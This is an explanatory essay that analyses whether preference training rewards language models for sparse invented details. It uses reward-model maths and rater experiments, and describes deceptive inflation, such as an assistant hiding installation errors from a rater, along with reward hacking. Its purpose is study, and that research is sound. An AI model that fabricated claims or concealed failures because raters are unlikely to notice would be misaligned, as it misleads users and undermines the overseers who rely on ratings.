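# Do preference-trained language models learn that small fabrications cost them little?

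## How preference training works and what the question means

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, an ability it learns from a very large body of writing. After this first stage of training, it continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it in further stages. One of these is preference training, which tunes the model to produce answers that raters prefer. The raters may be people paid to compare answers or other language models. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

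A rater comparing two short biographies of an unfamiliar chemist can tell in half a minute which one reads better. Checking whether the chemist won the prize mentioned in the last sentence takes longer, and the rater may not try. If raters regularly accept such details without checking them, training may reward the model for supplying them. The question is whether the model then learns to give answers that are mostly accurate but contain an occasional invented detail. An invented detail is a specific claim, such as a name, number, date or citation, that is false or baseless but stated as fact.

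Researchers usually call such claims hallucinations, or confabulations. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) define hallucination broadly, as content that is wrong, contradictory or "fabricated without a reliable grounding basis", and sort its causes into three stages: data, training and text generation. Preference training belongs only to the training stage. A model can invent a prize because its data were thin or its prompt was incomplete, so a fabrication alone doesn't show that the model learned to fabricate from its raters.

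### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training starts with a large set of choices. For a given prompt, the model writes two or more answers, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, the reward, which stands in for the raters' preference. Developers can also use a model judge, a general language model prompted to rate or compare answers.

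The usual bridge between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters: equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time.

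Suppose a user asks for a 100-word biography of that little-known chemist. The model can write a plain version with ten true claims, or it can add an eleventh, a prize she never won, which gives an error density of one false claim in eleven. Of 100 raters who compare the two versions, say 20 notice the invention and choose the plain one. The other 80 take the prize as one more concrete fact, and 60% of them prefer the fuller biography. The prize version then gets 48 votes against 52, and a reward model that fits these votes exactly scores it 0.08 points lower than the plain version. If only 10 raters notice, the prize version gets 54 votes, and the reward model scores it 0.16 points higher.

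These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The expected penalty for a fabrication is the detection rate, which is the probability that a rater notices the false claim, multiplied by the reward the answer loses when the rater does notice. Fabrication raises the expected reward when this penalty is smaller than the expected gain from raters who believe the extra detail. Raters applied the same standards in both cases above, but the detection rate fell from 20% to 10%, which was enough to turn a small loss into a small gain.

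The formula also has no term for the reason behind a vote. A rater who checked the prize and a rater who liked the rhythm of the sentence each contribute one choice. Unit tests can check code and a proof checker can check mathematics, but a biography has no equivalent test. When a program can check the answer, a reward that favors wrong answers is a mistake in the checker. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, contrast this with preference training, where the reward is meant to reflect what raters like and any systematic bias in it comes from their feedback.

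### From a reward to a changed model

With a reward in hand, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A model that chased the score without limit could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like, so the usual objective includes a brake, the KL penalty. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the tuned model π solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

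where *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, and π_base the model before tuning. The model gains by shifting probability toward answers with high reward, and it pays for moving away from the probabilities it started with. A large β here means a weak penalty and strong pressure toward the reward. (Many other papers put β in front of the KL term, where a large value means the reverse.)

This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

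$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}.$$

The tuned model is the old model with the probability of every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Practical algorithms only approximate this, but they come close when developers train a sufficiently flexible model to near convergence. Best-of-N sampling is a cruder method that leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, and increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

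The reweighting amplifies small differences in reward. Suppose the untuned model adds the prize one time in ten and writes the plain version otherwise, and β is 5. If 20 in 100 raters notice that the prize is invented, the tuned model adds it about 7% of the time. If 10 in 100 notice, the tuned model adds it about 20% of the time, nearly three times as often, even though nobody would spot the difference in reward in a single comparison.

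If the two versions had earned the same reward, the rate would have stayed at 10%, so leniency alone does not increase fabrication. For the rate to rise, the invention must also appeal to raters, or at least tend to appear in answers they like (Shapira and colleagues state the exact condition as a covariance).

### What counts as leniency, and what counts as fabrication

A rater could come to choose the biography with the false prize in three ways. She may not notice that the prize is false. She may notice but forgive the error, because it looks minor and the other ten claims are right. Or she may count the error against the biography but still choose it, because the fuller answer seems better informed and that matters more to her.

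Raters may choose an answer containing a fabrication because they missed the error, noticed it but didn't care, or minded it but valued the added detail more. People often confuse these cases, and comparison data can't separate them because all three produce the same vote. The remedies differ. A search tool helps raters who miss errors, but if raters notice errors and don't care, the developer has to change the instructions or the way errors count. If detail outweighs the error, the developer could increase the penalty raters give to errors or reduce the weight they give to detail. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter can ask raters to mark errors before they choose. She can also replace the false prize with a true sentence of the same length to see how much of the appeal comes from extra material of any kind.

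A similar ambiguity affects the model. It may write that the chemist won the prize because its training text falsely reported it. In that case it is mistaken, and would presumably give the same answer if asked directly about the chemist's awards. But it may also write this when nothing in it represents the claim as true. If asked directly, it would then say that it knows of no award, or give a different one each time. This is assertion without regard to the truth, which need not involve an intention to deceive. Researchers can look for it by comparing what a model asserts with its answers to direct questions, its stated confidence, or signals from its internal activity.

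Raters' votes contain little information about obscure chemists, so preference training is unlikely to give a model new false beliefs about them. But it could easily change how sure the model must be before it makes a claim. A model with nothing to add can abstain by saying "I don't know" or leaving the claim out, and a reward that favors full answers discourages abstaining. If lenient raters do teach fabrication, I expect the effect to appear mainly as claims that the model's other answers do not support.

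### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has included honesty and transparency as one of five core values since October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) holds its model, Claude, to standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many visions of human ethics. The passage, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives white lies as its example of what people commonly allow.

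The previous year's edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more relevant to the case of the prize. It ruled out even white lies by default and ranked the possible outcomes for an unsure model from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In one example, about the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and a range of 100 to 150 are both acceptable, but a flat "127" is a violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. He also quotes a new passage on reading users' intentions, in which OpenAI faults a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

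That ranking places a biography that omits the prize above one that invents it. In the comparison where only 10 raters noticed the invention, the reward favored the biography that included it. The ranking also treats each answer as entirely right or wrong, so it doesn't settle how to score a biography in which ten of eleven claims are right. A reward equal to the share of supported claims would give that biography 0.91 out of 1, while an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero.

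OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often earlier models complied. They wrote 596 test prompts covering the text-only parts of the Spec and had another model grade the replies. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. These rates are not specific to honesty, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute levels too seriously. The grading model also worked from a short rubric for each prompt, so it could overlook a plausible fabrication that the rubric does not mention.

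### Four links that evidence can test

The suspicion that preference training causes small fabrications depends on four linked claims, all of which must be true. Different studies test these claims, with different raters, models and tasks.

1. Raters penalize a single invented detail only a little. Rating experiments with people bear on this directly: researchers plant an error in a good answer and measure how far its rating falls. If one false claim reliably sank an answer, the chain would break here.

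2. Reward models and model judges inherit the leniency. The same planted errors can test automatic raters, and the result could go either way. A judge that has absorbed more chemistry than a paid rater may catch the false prize. A reward model that has picked up "specific detail wins" may score a false prize as highly as a real one.

3. Optimization exploits the leniency. Formal analysis shows when it should, and training experiments show whether it does, by comparing the same model before and after tuning. Invention is not the only way to earn a reward for detail, since true details earn it too. The temptation should therefore be greatest where the model's knowledge runs out, as with the obscure chemist. Much of the nearest evidence concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues define it for prompts that convey a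 false belief, and a plain request for a biography conveys none. Their general theorem, however, covers any trait of an answer that one can score, including the presence of an invented prize.

4. The result is sparse falsehood and not frequent falsehood. Studies of finished models bear on this when they count false claims per answer instead of marking whole answers right or wrong. If a second and third invention paid as well as the first, a model would have no reason to stop at one. A sparse pattern needs a cost that rises with the count. First-error tolerance, the case in which the first false claim costs less than each later one, would supply it.

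Developers can also test the chain by changing the penalty for a false claim or by making false claims easier for raters to detect. If fabrication then falls while everything else in the training stays the same, that is better evidence that leniency was a cause than any count of errors in a finished model.

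## What theory predicts when one false detail costs little

Suppose the model has nearly finished the chemist's biography and could add one more sentence, naming a prize. The sentence adds *b* to the reward, because raters like specific facts, and it does so whether or not the prize is real. The prize is real with probability *q*. If it isn't, a rater notices with probability *p*, the detection rate, and the answer then loses *L*. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward when

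$$b > (1-q)\,p\,L.$$

The right-hand side is the expected penalty for a false claim, *pL*, multiplied by the chance that the claim is false at all.

With *b* = 0.10, *q* = 0.3 and *L* = 1, if raters catch one false prize in five, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14. That is more than the 0.10 the sentence gains, so the model does better to leave it out. If raters catch only one in ten, the penalty falls to 0.07 and the model does better to include the sentence. The two options break even at a detection rate of about 14%.

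*q* describes a habit rather than a single sentence, because any one chemist's prize is either real or not. Suppose a model names a prize for each of 100 chemists about whom it has equally little information, and 30 of the prizes are real. Raters who catch one false prize in ten find 7 of the 70 fabrications. The model gains 10 points of reward from the added detail and loses 7, for a net gain of 3, and the other 63 fabrications go unnoticed.

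Solving the same inequality for *q* shows how sure the model has to be before a claim pays:

$$q > 1 - \frac{b}{pL}.$$

With the same *b* and *L*, the bar is 90% if raters catch every false prize, 80% if they catch half and 50% if they catch a fifth. If they catch one in ten, the bar is zero and an invented prize breaks even. The bar depends on *p* and *L* only through their product, so a rater who misses half the errors creates the same incentive as one who catches them all but deducts half as much.

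The gain *b* from a false detail depends on what the model would write instead. A biography can leave out the prize without anyone noticing, but a user who asks which prize the chemist won will notice an "I don't know", and if raters dislike that reply, a guess becomes more valuable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument about tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, but did not find the pattern this argument might lead one to expect, in which training increases fabrication most where the gain is greatest.

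### How missed errors become a small learned penalty

A reward model is trained on votes, without access to *p* or *L*, so the penalty has to be inferred from the votes. In the earlier example, raters who overlooked the false prize preferred the fuller biography 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.41. Raters who noticed it never chose that biography. Taken alone, their votes would imply an infinite penalty, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives a response zero chance of winning only when the reward gap is infinite.

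When raters who notice the false prize are mixed with raters who don't, the reward model learns only a small penalty for it, even though every rater who notices rejects the answer outright. If 10% notice, the answer's lead falls from 0.41 to 0.16, so the learned penalty is about 0.25. If 20% notice, the penalty is about 0.49. The false prize stops helping the answer once more than one rater in six notices it.

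Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same kind of dilution for raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If a fraction *f* of votes comes from affected raters, and the effect changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall vote share changes by *f*δ. A shift from 50% to 53% changes the learned reward gap by about 0.12. Their figures are also illustrative, but their argument about scale applies here too. Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes but not a tendency that most raters share, such as overlooking plausible details, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the diluted penalty.

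Even that precision is hard to get. Raters who work for the same vendor, under the same instructions and time limits, tend to make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that with clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. A reward penalty of 0.07 moves an evenly split vote by less than two percentage points, while the sampling error on 48 independent votes is about seven points.

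So the reward model can learn such a penalty only by pooling many comparisons and detecting what the false prizes have in common. If it can't distinguish them from real ones, it will apply the same average penalty to every prize attributed to an obscure chemist. In the running example, mentioning such a prize, real or invented, would then score 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 higher than leaving it out.

### Why a model might stop at two inventions

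The condition so far covers one sentence. With several sentences, the result depends on how the total penalty grows with the number of invented details, *k*. The table shows the net reward when each invention adds 0.10 and the total penalty follows one of four curves.

| Invented details | Convex penalty, 0.02*k*² | Low linear penalty, 0.07*k* | High linear penalty, 0.14*k* | Concave penalty, 0.15√*k* |
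|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

Under the convex penalty, each error adds a larger penalty than the one before, and the reward peaks at two or three inventions, a pattern called first-error tolerance. Under a linear penalty, either every invention raises the reward or none does, so the model has no reason to stop partway. Under the concave penalty, the first error adds a large penalty and later ones add little. A model with room for only two inventions should then make none, while a model with room for five should make all five.

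The simplest kinds of lenient rater produce a linear or concave penalty, not the convex one. A rater who spots each error independently and deducts the same amount every time produces a linear penalty. A rater who marks the answer down once, on finding anything wrong, produces a concave penalty. If this second rater has a 10% chance of spotting each error and deducts 1 point, the expected penalty for one, two and three errors is 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27, so each new error adds less than the last.

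The expected penalty is convex only if raters' attention or patience changes as errors accumulate. Suppose more errors make raters more suspicious, so that the chance of noticing any given error is 2% when there is one, 4% when there are two, and so on. The expected number of errors noticed is then 0.02*k*², the same as in the convex column. Or suppose a rater forgives the first error she notices and deducts one point for each after that. With a detection rate of 20%, the expected penalty is zero for one error, 0.04 for two and 0.11 for three, and the net reward peaks at four errors.

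A low penalty is therefore enough to produce fabrication. But a model that could invent many details will invent only a few if the penalty is convex, the detection rate rises with error density, or the gain shrinks with each added detail. The shrinking gain has the same effect as the other two because only the difference between gain and penalty matters. Sparse fabrication does not show that any of these conditions holds, since a model with a low linear penalty fills every gap it has, and its answers will also contain few fabrications if it has only two gaps.

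The economist Kartik finds a similar pattern in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, which models an informed sender who reports to an uninformed receiver and bears a cost for misrepresenting what he knows. The cost limits the sender's exaggeration, but he still almost always overstates, by an amount that depends on how intense the cost is.

### How optimization magnifies a small edge

How much a reward gap of 0.03 matters depends on the KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 means β = 100 in the notation used here. At the exact optimum, the odds of one answer against another change by a factor of *e* raised to β times the reward gap. A gap of 0.03 therefore multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20.

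If the untuned model names a prize in 10% of biographies, the tuned model names one in 69%. At the higher detection rate, where the edge was −0.04, the same calculation lowers the share from 10% to 0.2%. The factor depends on the units of reward as well as on β, so these figures show how sensitive the outcome can be, but they are not forecasts.

Best-of-N sampling is sensitive in another way, because only the ranking of the drafts matters. With 16 drafts, if the version with the prize scores even slightly higher than the version without it, it wins whenever it appears at least once. If a tenth of drafts include the prize, that happens about 81% of the time. If the version with the prize scores even slightly lower, it wins only when all 16 drafts include it.

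Real answers differ in more than one sentence, and Shapira and colleagues give the general version. Let *g* be any measurable behavior of an answer, such as its length or its agreement with the user. Their Theorem 1 states that tuning changes the average of *g* on a given prompt by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

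The covariance is over the untuned model's answers, and *Z* is a positive normalizing constant. Tuning makes the behavior more common exactly when the untuned model tends to show it in answers with a large exponential weight.

Now let *g* equal 1 if an answer contains an invented detail and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be the share of the untuned model's answers that contain one. The formula becomes

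$$\text{change in share}=\frac{s(1-s)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(βr) among answers with an invented detail and *m*₀ is the average among the rest. Two consequences follow. If the untuned model never invents anything on a prompt, *s* is zero and tuning has nothing to amplify, so the danger lies where the model already wavers. And inventions that merely accompany traits raters like, such as length or confidence, become more common with them unless the penalty for the errors outweighs those traits.

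Theorem 2 covers weak optimization. If the covariance between *g* and the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive, the behavior becomes more common for every β up to some positive limit. For invented details on a single prompt, the covariance is positive when answers that contain one have a higher mean reward than answers that don't.

These averages can point in opposite directions, because a few disastrous answers pull the mean down. Shapira and colleagues show that the sign of the mean gap depends on the average log-odds of the votes, not on the number of comparisons won. Imagine that nine in ten inventions are subtle and win 60% of votes against a plain answer, while the tenth is blatant and wins 1%. The subtle ones get a reward of 0.41 relative to the plain answer and the blatant one gets −4.6, for a mean of about −0.09. Because the mean is negative, very weak optimization makes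 inventions slightly rarer. But at β = 1 the average exponential weight of the inventions is 1.35, against 1 for plain answers, so if inventions made up 10% of answers before tuning, they make up 13% after it. Blatant cases fall from a tenth of all inventions to less than a thousandth.

In this way, preference training could remove the fabrications that raters catch while increasing the total number. A developer who checked only the obvious cases would see an improvement.

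The theorems assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model able to represent any preference, and exact optimization. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems meet none of these conditions and that reward models can fail in other ways under optimization pressure. In their experiments on sycophancy, the sign of the measured reward gap still predicted the direction of change.

### Raters who see only part of the truth

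The condition treats detection as chance, whereas *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models it as depending on what the rater can see. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater assigns some probability to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried to install it. When that probability is low enough, hiding failures becomes the best policy under the learned reward. In small simulations with artificial raters, the switch away from hiding errors came exactly where the theory predicted.

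The general argument is short. The rater forms a belief about what really happened and scores the answer by its expected value under that belief. Standard preference training, which takes these scores for judgments of the full truth, maximizes how good the answers look. Call their average apparent value *J*_obs and their average true value *J*. The difference is the average amount by which raters overestimate answers, *E*⁺, minus the average amount by which they underestimate them, *E*⁻:

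$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^{+}-E^{-}.$$

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so the difference between the two values is larger. Either overestimation has risen, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or reducing underestimation has lowered real value, which they call overjustification, or both. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent, only that raters end up with a rosier view than the facts support.

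Suppose a real prize adds 0.2 to the biography's value for the rater and a false one subtracts 0.3. A rater who trusts 90% of such claims values the sentence at 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15. If only 30% of them are true, its actual average value is −0.15. She overvalues it because she trusts such claims more than the model's accuracy warrants. If she knew the 30% figure, she would value the sentence correctly without checking any prizes. Lang and colleagues note more generally that this gap between estimated and actual value vanishes for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the model behaves. They call that case unrealistic, though raters could narrow the gap by learning which kinds of claim a model tends to invent.

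Other assumptions fit the biography less well. In their model the trained system observes everything, so the result applies most directly to fabrications that the language model could itself identify. If the chemist is obscure, it may be no better than the rater at spotting them. Their theorem also requires a fixed link between what happened and what the rater sees. A rater who looks up one claim in ten at random breaks that link, although the incentive to look good remains. The theorem also assumes that the rater judges what she believes happened by the same standard that defines true value, so it only covers errors she misses. If she notices the false prize and doesn't mind it, the answer counts as good. The theorem also can't predict how many inventions to expect, or even whether inflation will occur instead of overjustification.

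### A learner that confuses fluency with accuracy

The learner might draw the wrong lesson even if raters do their job well. In *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses between a fluent false answer, which wins approval with probability *P*_F, and a truthful answer that may be less fluent, which wins approval with probability *P*_T. A learner that tracked the two rates separately would settle on the truthful answer whenever *P*_T exceeds *P*_F.

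Theirs has only one parameter, θ. It assumes that the fluent answer wins approval with probability θ and the truthful one with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which both do well. If it currently gives the fluent answer a fraction *x* of the time, its best-fitting estimate is

$$\theta = x\,P_F + (1-x)(1-P_T),$$

and it chooses fluency when θ exceeds one half. Truth is then the only stable outcome if *P*_T is above 0.5 and *P*_F is below it. Making truth the better-paid option isn't enough. Raters must also reject the false answer more often than they accept it, and lenient raters would hardly do that to a good biography with one wrong prize in it.

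However, this trap applies in fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose raters approve the truthful answer 80% of the time and the fluent false one 60%. A learner that starts out always truthful estimates θ at 0.2 and stays truthful. A learner gets locked into falsehood only if it already gives the false answer more than 75% of the time. More generally, the formula implies that when both answers win approval more than half the time and the truthful one wins it more often, a learner must already choose falsehood in over half of cases to get locked in. A model that starts by fabricating only occasionally would therefore escape. When both approval rates are below one half, the theory predicts endless switching between the two answers. The theory doesn't predict a steady, low rate of small errors in either case.

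The experiments in *Epistemic Traps* don't settle whether preference training works this way, because they didn't change any model's weights. Xu and colleagues gave models from six families a choice between honesty and agreeing with a user's mistake, over 50 rounds, with the ten most recent results visible in the prompt. The models' behavior largely matched the predicted regions, including lock-in when both answers earned high rewards. But the models adapted to a reward history in their prompts, whereas preference training raises or lowers the probability of whole answers according to their scores. That procedure doesn't require fluency and accuracy to share one scale. A network could still generalize as if they did, for example by learning that a confident tone earns approval everywhere, but that would need a separate test.

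### Does truth carry any gradient?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes the bolder claim that the reward does not depend on truth at all. He argues that preference training makes a model indifferent to whether its statements are true, which is what defines bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, he writes, none of which indicates whether a statement is true, and the result is "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". His argument is conceptual and includes examples but no measurements.

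The condition for adding a detail shows that this is too strong whenever *p* is above zero. With *L* = 1 and raters who catch one false prize in ten, a real prize adds 0.10 points to the score and an invented one adds 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 on average, a difference of *pL*. The amplification that makes fabrication dangerous also favors truth. With β = 100 and a reward model that had learned the difference, tuning would multiply the odds of a real prize against an invented one by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Fabrication can still raise the score because the detail itself is attractive and the model often has no real prize to offer.

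DeVilling's description fits some cases. In one of his examples, a model tells a user when a package will arrive without having any shipping data. A rater can't check that, so *p* is close to zero. But in another, a model with no clock gives the exact time in Tokyo, which a rater could check in seconds. The gradient also disappears if raters reject true but surprising details as often as false ones, because a true claim then scores no higher than an invented one. And it disappears between individual prizes if the reward model can't distinguish real ones from false ones, even if the raters could. The remaining incentive is then to avoid the kinds of claim that are often wrong.

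Even if no one checks its details, a model won't necessarily become indifferent to their accuracy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a classic economic model of employees who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, and the rest of its motivation comes from the designer's real goals. Wang and Huang prove that effort on the uncovered aspects never exceeds the ideal level, and under symmetric conditions falls below it. That effort reaches zero only if the first bit of it brings a limited return.

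Suppose that fluency and accuracy matter equally, that the evaluation covers only fluency and gives it its true weight, and that quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is half and half, but accuracy gets only 20% when λ is 0.5 and 1% when λ is 0.9. Both shares amount to neglect, and the second is hard to distinguish from indifference. Accuracy stays above zero in this model because the designer's real goals have a weight of 1 − λ, which Wang and Huang assume and do not derive from training. For claims that no rater checks, the reward can't supply that weight, so it would have to come from what the language model learned before preference training and from a KL penalty strong enough to preserve it.

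## Experiments on how people penalize errors

An experimenter can measure the expected penalty *pL*, without knowing *p* or *L* separately, by adding an invented detail to a good answer and having raters compare it with the original. Adding two or three at a time also shows whether the penalty is convex, meaning that raters penalize each additional invented detail more than the last.

### One invented detail against three

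Wu and Aji (2023) used a similar design in *Style Over Substance*. They chose 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 types of answer to each question, and they checked and edited the answers by hand. The answers were about 100 or 50 words long. Some were correct, while others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones, about three major ones, or mistakes in spelling or grammar. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, much like the chemist's prize. For example, one answer recommends meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen".

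Wu and Aji paired every type with every other, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and two model judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts also judged 200 of the pairs, spending about two minutes on each. All held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were expert readers of English, not specialists in the subjects.

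Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players. An answer rated *D* points below its opponent should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}},$$

where a tie counts as half a win. The table shows how many points each type of answer lost relative to the correct 100-word answer.

| Change to the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
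| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

The answer with one fabrication trailed the correct answer by 17 points, so it should win about 48% of the crowd's comparisons between the two. The short correct answer trailed by 121 points and should win about 33%. Experts were only slightly stricter about the fabrication, with an expected win rate of 46%, and penalized it as much as a few spelling mistakes.

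Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with about 174 points to one unit of reward. The penalty for one invention is therefore about 0.10 units for the crowd, 0.14 for the experts and 0.39 for GPT-4. Whether inventing still raises a model's reward depends on how much the invention adds, which can be roughly estimated from the short answers. If the 50 missing words account for the crowd's 121 points, each word adds about 2.4 points, and one invention cancels the gain from seven words. For the experts and both model judges, the figure is nine or ten. An invented sentence such as "In 1962 she won the national prize for organic chemistry" has ten words, so by this estimate its length is about enough to offset the penalty.

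By this measure, the extra words in an invented sentence raise its answer's rating about as much as the invention lowers it, for all four kinds of rater. The estimate assumes that every extra word raises the rating equally, which can't remain true as answers get longer.

### Does the penalty bend?

Experts penalized the first error by 25 points and the next two by 113 together, or about 56 each. GPT-4 penalized the first by 67 points and the next two by about 104 each. Both penalty curves are convex, as first-error tolerance would produce. The crowd's curve is nearly straight, with 17 points for the first error and 21 for each later one. Claude-1's is slightly concave, with 55 points for the first error and about 41 for each later one.

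For the 50-word answers, by contrast, the first error lowered experts' ratings by 65 points and each later error lowered them by about 45. GPT-4's ratings fell by 108 points for the first error and about 68 for each later one. Claude-1's fell by nearly the same amount for each, 55 points for the first and 53 for later ones. The crowd rated the 50-word answer with one error 32 points higher than the one with none.

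Error density might reconcile the two sets of results. One error in 50 words has the same density as two in 100. Answers with one, two, three and six errors per 100 words lost 25, 65, 138 and 156 points in the experts' ratings, so the penalty starts low, climbs steeply and then levels off. The losses in GPT-4's ratings follow a similar pattern. A model rated this way would score better if it kept its fabrications sparse. But this pattern was identified after the fact from four noisy numbers.

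The ratings are noisy. Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, which implies a standard error of roughly 60 points on each rating. The experts' 25-point loss and the bend in their curve are both well within that. The crowd saw each type 880 times, for a standard error of about 12 points. Its 17-point loss is no larger than the standard error on a difference between two ratings, so the true penalty could be zero or twice as large. GPT-4's bend is the clearest of the four, but by the same rough estimate it is less than two standard errors from a straight line. The comparison with answer length is much more reliable, because the crowd's 121 points are far outside the noise.

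The crowd and the experts also agreed very little with each other or with the model judges. Cohen's kappa, where zero means agreement by chance and one means full agreement, was 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, and between 0.09 and 0.14 for every pairing of people with a model judge. It was 0.51 between the two model judges.

Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so the correct and faulty answers differ in more than the error. For example, the correct answer about stress lists exercise, diet and sleep, while the one with minor errors names tennis, yoga and running a marathon. A rater who likes specific suggestions might prefer the faulty answer, which would make the penalty for the error look smaller than it is. But a model that invents details also gives raters specifics and errors together, so the net penalty is still relevant to what training would reward.

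### Overlooked or outweighed

The crowd took off 66 points for about three major errors, only seven more than for three minor ones. The major errors were easy to spot. For example, the answer on stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Many of the crowd workers therefore probably skimmed the answers, even though the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice.

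GPT-4 was lenient at least partly for a different reason, which was that it gave too little weight to errors it had found. Wu and Aji read its written justifications and found that it sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one, even after pointing out the errors. It also penalized bad grammar more than three major falsehoods. Asking for a separate accuracy rating sharpened GPT-4's judgments, but not the crowd's.

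Both model judges date from 2023, but newer models still miss planted errors. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, found that Gemini 3.0 Pro caught half of the errors planted in single documents, and caught absurd insertions more often than plausible reversals of meaning. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that models were moderately good at detecting false statements but worse at locating and correcting them.

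Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much different kinds of error affect raters' scores. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. In a regression that predicted the score from the marked errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

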